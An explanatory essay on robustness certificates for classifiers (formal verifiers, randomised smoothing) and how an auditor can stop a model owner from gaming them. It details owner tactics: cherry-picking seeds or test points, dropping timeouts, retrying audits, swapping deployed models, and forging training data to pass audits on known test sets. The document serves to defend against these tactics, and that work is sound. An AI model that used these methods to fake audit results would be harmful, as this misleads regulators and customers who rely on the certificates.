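# Issuing robustness certificates when the model owner controls the randomness, the test points or the verifier

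## What a robustness certificate claims and what the owner can influence

A robustness certificate is a statement that small changes to an input will not change a machine-learning model's answer. Such statements are needed because of adversarial examples. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly gets the altered copy wrong. A car's vision system might miss a pedestrian this way. Researchers have proposed many training methods to harden models, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Testing a model against known attacks can only show that those attacks failed. A certificate covers every change up to a stated size, including changes nobody has thought to try.

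The party that wants the certificate usually holds the model, and often also picks the inputs, runs the random sampling or supplies the software. The theorem behind the certificate assumes that all of this was done correctly. If the owner has manipulated any of it, the certificate may be false even though the theorem is true. An auditor therefore needs to know what the certificate claims and which parts of the claim depend on trusting the owner.

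### Local robustness

A classifier f gives every class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. It is locally robust at an input x of class y if, for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, y scores higher than any other class. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses this definition, as does most work on classifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) instead requires that the vector of outputs move by at most δ when the input moves by at most ε. A classifier can meet this second definition and fail the first, because near a boundary between two classes a small movement of the outputs can still change the answer.

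The bars in ‖x′ − x‖ denote a distance measure, and a radius is meaningful only if that measure is specified. Two are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 2/255 lets every pixel change by up to two brightness steps out of 255. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Cohen and colleagues note that a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

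"Local" means that the claim covers only inputs near one particular input, called the test point. To describe a whole model, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct classifications because a model that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly robust.

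### Searching for a counterexample

One way to obtain a certificate is to run a verifier, software that tries to prove a property of a neural network. The user supplies the network, a condition P on the inputs (e.g. within ε of this image) and a condition Q on the outputs (e.g. class y scores highest). The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. It reports that it found one, that none exists, or that the result is inconclusive.

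"Unknown" is common because the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Fast verifiers compute a range that contains all the network's possible outputs but may be wider than necessary. If y still scores highest at the worst end of that range, no counterexample exists. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Complete verifiers then split the problem into cases, such as a given neuron being on or off, and bound each case separately until all are settled or time runs out.

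*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules of an annual contest between these tools. A correct "found" or "none exists" earned ten points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. The penalty gave developers a strong reason to avoid mistakes, but eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking its counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer beside 3,164 solved instances. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94, and an early prototype called Agate had 955.

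A "found" answer is easy to check because anyone can run the network on the reported input, though rounding causes trouble close to a boundary. In earlier years the organisers allowed a small tolerance on the conditions, so two contradictory answers could both pass as correct. In 2026 they ran each submitted input in one fixed software environment and let it refute another tool's answer only if it violated the property with no tolerance. A "none exists" answer can be checked in a comparable way only if the verifier also writes a proof file that a separate program can check.

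Timeouts also affect certified accuracy. In the same competition report, α,β-CROWN tried to verify six image classifiers on 10,000 test points each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per point. The hardest to verify was a widened convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at ε = 2/255. The network classified 85.37% of the points correctly, and the verifier certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The true share of correct and robust points therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, and only the lower figure should be called certified accuracy. An owner who silently dropped the 1,433 timeouts from the count could report 70.4%, even though each individual result would be genuine.

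The verifier also examines a different copy of the network from the one customers use, so strictly the certificate applies only to that copy. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers read a version of the model translated into an exchange format called ONNX, and that verification may use real numbers where the running program uses rounded ones.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing produces a different kind of certificate and needs no access to the network's internals. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier, g. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give to x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The certificate covers g but not f.

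No one can compute that most likely class exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure runs f on a small batch of noisy copies of x, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most frequent class as the candidate. It then draws n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and counts the votes for the candidate. The fresh draw is there because a class that led the first batch by luck would carry its luck into the estimate if the same votes counted twice. From the count the procedure computes the Clopper-Pearson lower bound p, a standard statistical bound that lies above the candidate's true share with probability at most α. If p is no more than one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the candidate class with the certified radius

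R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function: it turns a probability into the number of standard deviations below which that much of the bell curve lies.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose an attacker shifts x by δ, and we know only that f assigns the candidate class to at least a share p of the noise cloud around x. By a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, the classifier that fits this description and has the lowest candidate share after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its candidate share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so the candidate keeps its majority under any such shift, whatever the internals of f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote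 shares alone.

The certified radius is largest when all 100,000 copies vote for the same class. If the true share of votes for that class were p, the chance of n unanimous votes would be pⁿ. With α = 0.001, setting pⁿ equal to α gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The inverse normal of that number is about 3.81, so the certified radius is at most 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. This limit is visible in the published results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1.0. Raising the limit to 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for other classes, p falls to about 0.989 and the radius drops from 3.81σ to about 2.29σ.

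Even if everybody is honest and all the software is correct, a certificate can be wrong with probability up to α. The random noise may happen to make the model look more robust than it is, and the procedure then returns a radius that is too large. With α = 0.001, this happens on average in at most one run in a thousand. This value of α does not mean that one small change in a thousand fools the model. Any particular radius is either right or wrong, and the reader cannot tell which from the radius itself.

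Each point's certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, so an auditor should allow for up to ten false certificates on average over a test set of 10,000 points. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the raw share of certified points the "approximate" certified accuracy and derive a correction that turns it into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy for that test set. For their 49% on 500 ImageNet images, the correction gives about 48%, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bound itself fails. They left the correction out of their main results because they judged the difference negligible. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a certificate can include the corrected figure with almost no extra computation. Neither figure is valid if the owner repeats the sampling and submits only the best run.

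The certificate guarantees that the answer of g will not change within the certified radius, but a service running after certification only approximates g. Making 100,000 model calls for every query is impractical, so the service takes a smaller vote and abstains when the result is close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the true majority, but can push its share of the vote close to one half and so force the service to abstain at a high rate.

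Cohen and colleagues attacked their own ImageNet classifier to test how much harm an overstated radius does. They found an input that changed the answer within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the points they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%. A certificate that doubles the radius is therefore wrong about half the time for this model, and the real proportion could be higher because the attack may have missed some cases.

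### The owner, the auditor and the relying party

The model owner seeks the certificate, the auditor decides whether to issue it, and the relying party, such as a customer, regulator or user, acts on it without repeating the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) uses the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. The company wants to keep the model secret, the auditor wants to know whether it is accurate, and a customer with a denied claim wants to know that the denial came from the model the auditor approved.

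Luck and colleagues assume that the owner may submit any model parameters and any data. They contrast this with data poisoning, where an outsider corrupts the training data and the owner is the victim. In an audit, the owner is the possible attacker, and instructing it to follow a safe procedure does not help because a dishonest owner can ignore the instruction. They assume that the auditor follows the rules but may try to learn the owner's secrets. Checking the owner does not protect against a corrupt auditor.

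Either kind of certificate leaves the owner a good deal to influence, as the table sets out.

| What the owner may control | With a deterministic verifier | With randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | test points, ε, the file that states the property | test points, σ, n and α |
| Noise | plays no part in the guarantee | the seed (the starting value of the pseudo-random sequence) and the generator |
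| Execution | hardware, time limit, which network the verifier loads | the model calls that produce the votes |
| Verifier build | version, settings, altered source code, translation of the model | the script that counts votes and computes p |
| Reported result | timeouts left out, unfavourable points left out | the best of several runs, the uncorrected accuracy |

Some of these, such as the file that states the property, are harder to inspect than they look. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the one-line definition of robustness takes a couple of thousand lines when written out for a small image classifier with ten classes in the format verifiers then used. An auditor who receives such a file from the owner will not notice by eye that one pixel has a narrower range than the rest. It is easier for the auditor to generate the file from the test point and ε than to check the owner's version.

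### Three kinds of owner

Owners can end up with a false or misleading certificate in different ways, and a check that catches one may miss another.

Some owners select among true results, for example by trying several radii, sets of test points or noise seeds and submitting whichever result came out best. An auditor who repeats the computation with the same inputs and seed will get the same answer and may feel reassured, but this check can't reveal the selection because the evidence is in the runs the auditor has not seen.

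An owner may also fabricate results. It can edit the vote count, patch the verifier to report that no adversarial example exists, or run everything on a more robust model than the one it sells. An auditor can expose this by repeating the work on their own machine with the model being sold, and the main obstacle is the computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, or about 15 hours for their 500 test points.

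The last case is an honest owner whose tools somebody else has tampered with. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) study this case in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. In their example, an analyst looks for enemy tanks in satellite images and uses randomised smoothing to decide how far to trust each detection, but an attacker has altered the random number generator so that the certified radii are wrong. The attacker may want them too large, so that the analyst trusts a detection that a small change would overturn, or too small, so that the analyst doubts a sound one or wastes computing time on it. Because the owner believes the radii are correct, questioning the owner doesn't reveal the error, and repeating the certification with the same generator may well reproduce it. Only using different tools or directly examining the ones in use can reveal it. The wrong answers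 in the 2026 competition are a similar case, since a bug in a verifier also misleads an honest owner.

An auditor rarely knows which of these owners it is dealing with. An honest company may also start selecting results without much thought, by rerunning a disappointing job and keeping the second result. It seems safer to design the procedure for all three than to judge the owner's character.

### What the auditor can see

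How much an auditor can check independently depends on its access to the model. An auditor with the weights can choose and run its own verifier, draw its own noise and count the votes itself. It still has to make sure that the owner will deploy those same weights.

An auditor with only query access, often called black-box access, sends inputs and sees answers. This rules out deterministic verifiers, which need the network itself, but it suffices for randomised smoothing because the theorem assumes nothing about f. Certifying 500 points at 100,000 votes each takes 50 million queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum in any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, and that the results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The second claim is too strong if the owner is dishonest,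 because it holds only when the same system answers the auditor and the customers. An owner who receives 100,000 noisy copies of one photograph could easily recognise the audit and answer with a different system.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. Access to the weights allows stronger attacks on the model, and access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results helps the auditor decide where to look. They also conclude that readers cannot interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had. A robustness certificate should therefore state the auditor's level of access, which is easy to add.

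The auditor may also see nothing of the model except a commitment, a short value such as a salted hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. A commitment alone supports no conclusion about robustness, so the owner has to add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It can show, for instance, that the committed model answers a certain share of a given dataset correctly. In the scheme that Luck and colleagues describe, each answer a customer receives after the audit can also come with a proof that the committed model produced it. These proofs guarantee that the owner performed the stated computation on the committed model, but not that the dataset was fair. If the weights are public, the proofs don't need to hide them, so a simpler kind that takes less computation gives the same guarantees. In that case, a relying party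 with enough computing power can also repeat the certification itself.

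## Fixing the model, the claim and the number of attempts

At the start of an audit, the owner should fix the model and the exact claim, before anyone chooses a test point or draws any noise. Otherwise, the owner could train a model to pass only on the chosen test points, or adjust the claim to fit the results. A commitment lets the owner fix the model without publishing it.

### How a commitment works

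Luck and colleagues define a commitment as the output of a function Commit(m; ρ), where m is the content and ρ is a string of fresh random bits. To open the commitment, the owner reveals m and ρ, and anyone can recompute the output and compare it with the commitment. The function must be hiding, meaning that the output reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a different content that opens the same commitment.

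A salted hash is the usual way to fix a model. The owner appends a random string, the salt, to the model file and runs both through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. If the owner later changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches. The salt matters when an outsider could guess the hashed content. Researchers tend to use only a handful of noise levels, so if the owner hashed the noise level without a salt, anyone could hash each candidate and see which one matched.

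Usually only the weights need to stay secret, though sometimes the architecture does too. The owner can publish everything else in plain text beside the commitment, so that relying parties can see what the certificate covers.

### What the owner has to fix

A hash of the weights alone does not fix the model, because what the model computes also depends on its architecture, meaning the layers, their order and the functions between them. Suppose an owner keeps the weights and adds a last step that divides every score by 100. The highest-scoring class stays the same for every input, so customers who see only the class notice nothing, but the scores now move a hundred times less when the input changes. If robustness is defined as the outputs moving by at most δ, the model now passes at a δ a hundred times smaller.

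The property file that a verifier reads does not identify the model either. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the standard format for these files, in which a file deliberately names no particular network. Users don't have to rewrite the file when they export the model again, but the same file fits any network with the same input and output shapes. The certificate therefore has to include the hash of the network file. Some users also leave out the version of ONNX, the network format, and Roy and colleagues want them to record it. ONNX keeps changing and has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

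The owner should fix the number format as a separate item. The first version of VNN-LIB, which most tools adopted, gave users no way to state whether the network computes with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or something coarser. An owner could certify a 32-bit model and sell an unchecked, compressed 8-bit copy that is cheaper to run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that, even without compression, a verifier may correctly bound the full-precision output and still miss outputs that the network produces on the machines where it runs. All the verifiers known to its authors had this problem, and they expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions about those machines. The owner should therefore also fix the hardware and software libraries.

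Preprocessing is probably the easiest place to inflate a radius. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) points out that developers often normalise inputs while the program runs, outside the network that the verifier examines. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the program divides them by 0.25. A change of 2/255 in the normalised image is then a change of only 0.5/255 in the photograph. An owner who certifies the network at ε = 2/255 without mentioning the normalisation therefore reports a radius four times the one certified for the photograph.

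If preprocessing can stretch distances by a factor of at most L, a radius R measured after preprocessing guarantees a radius of only R/L before it. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) derives this for networks that encode an image before adding noise. Here L is 4. Similarly, if the program enlarges a 56×56 image to 224×224 by repeating each pixel sixteen times, the ℓ2 norm of every change to the image becomes four times as large. Cohen and colleagues note that genuine high-resolution images also allow larger radii, because they tolerate more noise before their content disappears. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is therefore a weaker result on a large image than on a small one. The certificate should give the image size and the radius in the units of the input as the customer supplies it.

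With randomised smoothing, the noise level σ is part of the classifier. A low σ usually preserves accuracy and a high σ allows larger radii, so an owner who leaves σ open can quote the accuracy of one classifier and the radius of another. The owner can also choose the most favourable σ for each image and put it into the formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), but the formula assumes that the classifier uses the same σ at neighbouring inputs. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that a valid radius with varying noise can never exceed the one from the constant-noise formula at the same σ and vote share, so the owner would be presenting an upper limit as a guarantee. The number of pixels also strongly affects the valid radius.

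The abstention rule must be fixed in advance because an owner can drop abstentions from the count, just as it can drop a verifier's timeouts. The owner could also submit a cautious version that abstains whenever the vote is close, then sell one that always answers. The record should include the number of votes and the share needed for an answer.

The choice of norm can change a radius more than any of these. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) states that a radius in the ℓp norm also holds in the ℓq norm if p is greater than q, and otherwise shrinks by a factor of d^(1/p − 1/q), where d is the number of input values. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) finds that a published ℓ1 radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, implies an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.072. By the same rule, an ℓ2 radius of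 1.0 on a 224×224 colour image guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.66/255, less than one brightness step per pixel.

The radius must also be fixed before the results are known. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, verified small networks that recognise handwritten digits. On average, the verifier proved robustness for 81.6% of the inputs at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at ε = 0.008. These radii differ by only about half a brightness step, so an owner who picks the radius afterwards can largely choose its score. The pass mark must be fixed beforehand for the same reason. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, puts the hash of the configuration, the pass mark, the confidence level and an expiry date into a single claim, and any change to the configuration ends the claim.

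### Matching the deployed model to the certified one

A relying party who receives the model file and the salt can hash them and compare the result with the certificate in seconds. If the model runs on the owner's servers, the customer sees only its answers, so the owner could publish the hash of the certified model and run a different one.

A proof of inference deals with this. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a setup in which the architecture is public, and the provider publishes a commitment to the weights and returns a proof with every answer. The customer's software accepts the proof only if some set of weights opens the commitment and makes the declared architecture give that answer to that input. The customer must also check that the commitment is the one on the certificate, which is easier if the auditor signs the commitment. The proof may not cover every step. If it leaves out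 normalisation, the owner can change the normalisation after the audit and the proofs will still pass.

Proofs that cover the whole computation are slow to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference of Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. The proof was 183 kB and took 2.36 seconds to check. Smoothing multiplies the proving time because each answer needs many model calls. At the same speed, a vote of only 100 calls would take almost eleven hours to prove, though an image classifier with fewer weights should need far less.

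The paper's own protocol is much faster. The provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values of the computation, then reveals only those along one path through the network. The customer receives about 3.4 MB and checks it in 12.44 milliseconds. Because one path covers only a small part of the computation, a single proof presumably gives weaker assurance than a zkLLM proof, and a customer would need to check many answers to catch an owner who cheats occasionally. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reduces the work in a different way. The provider fixes the weights once, before making any proof and without revealing them, and the work per proof grows with the number of weights a query uses. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their blocks for each query, but not with models that use all their weights every time.

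deVadoss proposes a less demanding option, in which the cloud platform that hosts the model compares what it runs with the certified configuration. deVadoss notes that this check detects only mismatches with what the owner declared, so anything missing from the declaration can change unnoticed. Customers also have to trust the platform instead of the owner.

### Repeated attempts

An owner whose model fails may simply try again, and any test on a finite number of points has some chance of passing a model that should fail. Luck and colleagues calculate that 10,000 fresh test points keep this chance below 0.001 for a model whose error rate is at least four percentage points above the allowed rate. If an owner makes u independent attempts, each with false-pass probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

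1 − (1 − q)^u.

With q = 0.001, that is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Retrying with new noise seeds follows the same arithmetic.

The formula describes the worst case, a model that narrowly misses the standard. The owner of such a model is also the most tempted to retry. Much worse models gain little from retries. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 audits, each with 400 test cases and a failure limit of 5%. About three in ten of the submitted systems were unacceptable. When these systems had a failure rate of exactly 5%, at least one passed in 23% of the sequences. When their failure rate was 8%, at least one passed in only 0.02%.

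An auditor can keep a register in which every commitment counts as an attempt from the moment the owner submits it, and state on the certificate how many attempts came before. The register should list attempts by company and product. If it listed only hashes, an owner could change one weight and appear to be making a first attempt. An owner can also hide earlier attempts by splitting one product into several or by going to another auditor, so auditors would need a shared register and some way of knowing which companies are related.

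Withdrawals have to count as failures. In the procedure that Luck and colleagues propose, the owner commits, receives the test points and then proves its score on them. It can therefore work out the score before proving anything and, if the score is too low, blame a technical fault and ask to start again. An honest owner with a genuine fault need not be harmed by this rule, because it can repeat the calculation with the same commitment and test points and should get the same score.

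The auditor can also divide the acceptable error among the attempts. To keep the total at or below 0.001 over ten attempts, the auditor can allow 0.0001 for each. If the number of attempts is unknown, the auditor can allow 0.0005 for the first and halve the amount for each later attempt. These amounts never add up to more than 0.001, and the limit holds even if the attempts are not independent. A regulator could also set one total error limit for a company and let the company divide it among its products.

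In deVadoss's simulations, only 21% of the acceptable systems passed when the allowance was halved at each attempt, compared with 94% when every attempt got the full allowance. Most of that loss comes from keeping every test at 400 cases. With the error bound that Luck and colleagues use, each halving requires about 870 more test points, so the first attempt needs about 10,400 and the tenth about 18,200. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and at that rate 870 points take about 27 hours on one graphics card. It seems fair to charge the owner for this extra testing.

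deVadoss also simulated α-investing, in which an owner spends some of its error budget on each attempt and earns some back with each pass. It passed 92% of the acceptable systems, but at least one system at the failure limit got through in 34% of the sequences. The scheme limits only the share of false certificates among all those issued. That may suit a regulator who oversees hundreds of systems, but it is less useful to a customer who depends on one of them.

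### Submitting the best of many models

An owner can also select before the audit begins, by training many models and submitting the best. Training is partly random, since a seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Le and Cao measured how much this seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten small four-layer networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ten to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The ten models in each group differed only in their seed. Training stopped once a model reached 99.4% accuracy on the digits or 84% on the Mars photographs. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for up to five minutes per image.

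The digit models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness, the share of the 100 images for which the verifier found a proof, had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points. To test whether a seed that scores well on some images also scores well on others, Le and Cao split the images into two halves of 50 and calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the two halves.

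| Images | ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% |
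| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

If ten equally robust models each had a 62% chance of passing each image, their scores on 100 images would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The standard deviation for the Mars models at ε = 0.0006 was 5.9 points, so much of the difference between them may be luck with the particular images. For the digits at ε = 0.007, the same calculation gives 5.0 points, far below the measured 28.9, so some seeds did produce much more robust models. With only ten models, though, a measured correlation of 31% is compatible with anything from about −40% to 79%. Le and Cao also normalised their images without specifying whether ε applies before or after that step, an ambiguity that a certificate should avoid.

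They argue against submitting the model with the best seed. Choosing a seed by its verification result is tuning the model on the test, and a large gain from the seed alone gives little confidence that the model has learned the structure of the problem. They acknowledge the counterargument that a certificate covers one specific model, not the method that produced it. For an audit, I think this is mostly right if the test points are fresh. An owner can train a thousand models, choose one using its own data and commit to it. If the auditor then tests that model once, on points that played no part in the choice, the score is as trustworthy as if the owner had trained only one.

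Putting the score used to select a model on its certificate is a problem because the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For the Mars models at ε = 0.0006, that is about nine points, and because the correlation is so low, less than half of that lead would probably remain on new images. If the auditor tests several candidates for the same owner, each counts as an attempt, and the winner needs a second test on new points for a score the certificate can quote. If the test points are public, the owner can select a model privately, and the register will show only one attempt.

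Even a properly measured score applies only to the committed weights. If the owner of the best digit model retrains it with a new seed for a routine update, its accuracy will hardly change, but its certified robustness could fall by tens of points. Le and Cao found a gap of 83 points between their best and worst models. The updated model has a new hash and needs a new certificate.

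## Choosing test points the owner cannot prepare for

Once the owner has committed to a model and a claim, someone has to choose the test inputs. A certified radius covers only the area around one input, and customers will send others. To draw conclusions about those other inputs, the auditor needs a source of test points that are typical of them and that the owner could not have specifically prepared the model for.

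| Source of the test points | What the owner can do | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| The owner selects them | leave out the points that fail | the model is robust at those points |
| A public benchmark | fit the model to exactly those points | the model is robust at those points |
| The auditor draws fresh points after the commitment | nothing in advance, but it may see the points during the audit | an estimate for all inputs of the same kind |
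| The auditor keeps the points secret | nothing, unless scores or queries give the points away | the same estimate, and the auditor can use the points again for a while |

### Points the owner selects

An owner can report a certified accuracy of 100% for a model that a verifier can certify at only 60% of the inputs customers send. The owner collects 1,700 such inputs, runs the verifier on all of them and submits 1,000 of the roughly 1,020 that pass. An auditor who repeats the verification will confirm all 1,000.

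A careful owner would drop only some of the failures. Dropping half of the 680 leaves 1,020 certified points out of 1,360, so the owner can report 75%, which looks much more natural than 100%. An owner may also do this without meaning to cheat. An engineer who removes blurred or badly lit photographs before the test, as honest quality control, may remove many of the inputs where the model is fragile.

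Suppose the owner claims that every input certifies when the true share is 60%. Ten fresh random inputs would probably expose this, because the chance that all ten certify is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Exposing a false claim of 75% takes more points, but a model with a true share of 60% would reach 75% on 100 fresh points less than once in 500 tries. In both cases the auditor needs its own access to inputs of the kind customers send. The owner usually knows best what those are, so it makes sense to let it describe them, or even nominate some extra points. The certificate should then report the result on the nominated points separately.

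### Public benchmarks and forged training data

With a public test set, the owner can't quietly drop points because everyone knows what the set contains. But the owner knows this too, and can build a model that does well on those points and badly elsewhere.

Luck and colleagues show an attack in which the owner constructs its training data around the known test points. The trained model gives the answers the auditor wants to see at those points and whatever answers the owner prefers everywhere else. The owner follows the agreed training procedure, so a cryptographic proof that it did so would also pass.

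The experiments used six datasets common in fairness research: ACSEmployment, Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit, and Communities & Crime. Each contains records about people or places, and the model has to choose between two answers for each record. For each dataset, 30% of the records were held out to represent future customers, and the owner received a test set of 1,000 records, or 500 for the small German Credit set. The models were decision trees, which reach an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about a record. In the most extreme case, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was right on less than 30% of new records from the same source. Ordinary overfitting doesn't push accuracy that far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the result reflects what the owner wanted the model to learn.

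The owner can also steer the model towards a particular goal. One variant imitated an insurer that saves money by denying claims. The model's accuracy approached 100% on the test set, but it denied almost everyone outside it. When Luck and colleagues attacked fairness audits on three of the datasets, the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive answers was close to zero on the test set and close to its maximum of one elsewhere. A third attack targeted differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record affects the trained model much. This attack did not require knowing any test set, because the owner could break an assumption of the guarantee through its choice of training data.

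Luck and colleagues prove that an owner who knows the test set can always forge training data that passes Welch's t-test against it for every feature, at any significance level. An auditor might use this standard test to check whether the training and test data could come from populations with the same average. In one comparison, the test statistic for age was 0.65 with honest training data and 0.003 with forged data, so the forged data resembled the test set more closely than the honest data did. Levene's test, which compares how widely the values are spread, did not reveal the attack either. An auditor could treat an unusually close match as a warning sign, but the owner can respond by making the match slightly worse. The proof covers a broad family of tests, and Luck and colleagues doubt that any test outside it would work reliably, though they have not ruled this out.

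They then examined nine published schemes for auditing a hidden model with cryptographic proofs and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed. In one, the owner supplies the test data. In another, the auditor has to trust that the committed training data are the real ones, and in the third, the proof covers only the training procedure. Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote this analysis, had also co-written two of these three schemes. The remaining three vulnerable schemes prove accuracy on a given dataset without specifying when the owner first sees it, and their designers mention public datasets as a possible use. The cryptography in all six may be sound, but each proof is about one dataset, and the auditor wants to know how the model behaves on other inputs.

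### What carries over to robustness

Luck and colleagues tested accuracy, fairness and privacy, but not robustness radii. The most important difference is that an owner can't forge a radius this way. If a verifier proves that no input within ε of a test point changes the model's answer, the proof holds however the owner trained the model. A customer who sent one of the test points would have the protection the certificate describes.

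Certified accuracy, like accuracy, is the share of test points with a particular yes-or-no property, and an owner who knows the points can give a model that property at those points alone. Suppose the model used in randomised smoothing stores the public test images with their correct labels and gives every query the label of the nearest stored image. Suppose also that each test image is an ℓ2 distance of 5 from the nearest other stored image, which for CIFAR-10 means a typical difference of about 23 brightness steps per pixel value. With σ = 0.25, the chance that noise moves a copy closer to that other image is Φ(−10), effectively zero. All 100,000 noisy copies therefore vote for the correct class, and the certified radius reaches its limit of 0.95. The certified accuracy is then 100% at any radius below 0.95, although the model has learned nothing about photographs in general.

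No real owner would sell that model, because customers would soon notice how bad it is. A more plausible owner would sell a normal model that is unusually robust around the benchmark images and fragile elsewhere, and customers who are not under attack would see nothing wrong. It is less clear how well this works with a deterministic verifier. The network must be robust around thousands of separate points and also simple enough there for the verifier to prove it, which is probably harder than memorising labels. Luck and colleagues' only neural-network result on real data is also weaker than their results for trees. Their networks, which were large and shallow to encourage memorisation, averaged 88.82% accuracy on the test set and 69.83% on held-out records. A gap of 19 points would still be serious for a certificate.

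An owner can also benefit from knowing only part of the test set. Suppose it knows a share s of the points and has prepared the model to pass on all of them, while the model fails on a share e of all other inputs. The test then shows a failure rate of e(1 − s). With e = 40% and s = 50%, the reported certified accuracy is 80% when the true figure is 60%. The same arithmetic applies if the auditor draws "fresh" points at random from a public collection, because the owner may have prepared for the whole collection.

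### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is to fix the model before the test points exist. Their protocol has three steps.

1. The owner computes a commitment to its model and sends it to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n points independently at random from the population that the certificate is about, and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the pass mark on those n points, and the auditor checks the proof.

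An auditor who holds the weights can replace the last step by running the test itself. But the order of the first two steps matters, because the statistics assume that the model doesn't depend on the sample.

Let t be the failure rate that the auditor is willing to accept and δ a margin for sampling error. The model passes if its failure rate on the sample is at most t + δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, the chance that the rate on the sample differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most

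2 exp(−2nδ²).

This probability therefore bounds both the chance that a model with a true failure rate of t or less fails the audit and the chance that a model with a true rate above t + 2δ passes. For rates in between, either result is possible.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the bound is about 0.0007. Halving the margin to δ = 0.01 takes four times as many points, n = 40,000, to get the same bound. Luck and colleagues give both sample sizes as enough to keep each kind of error at or below 0.001.

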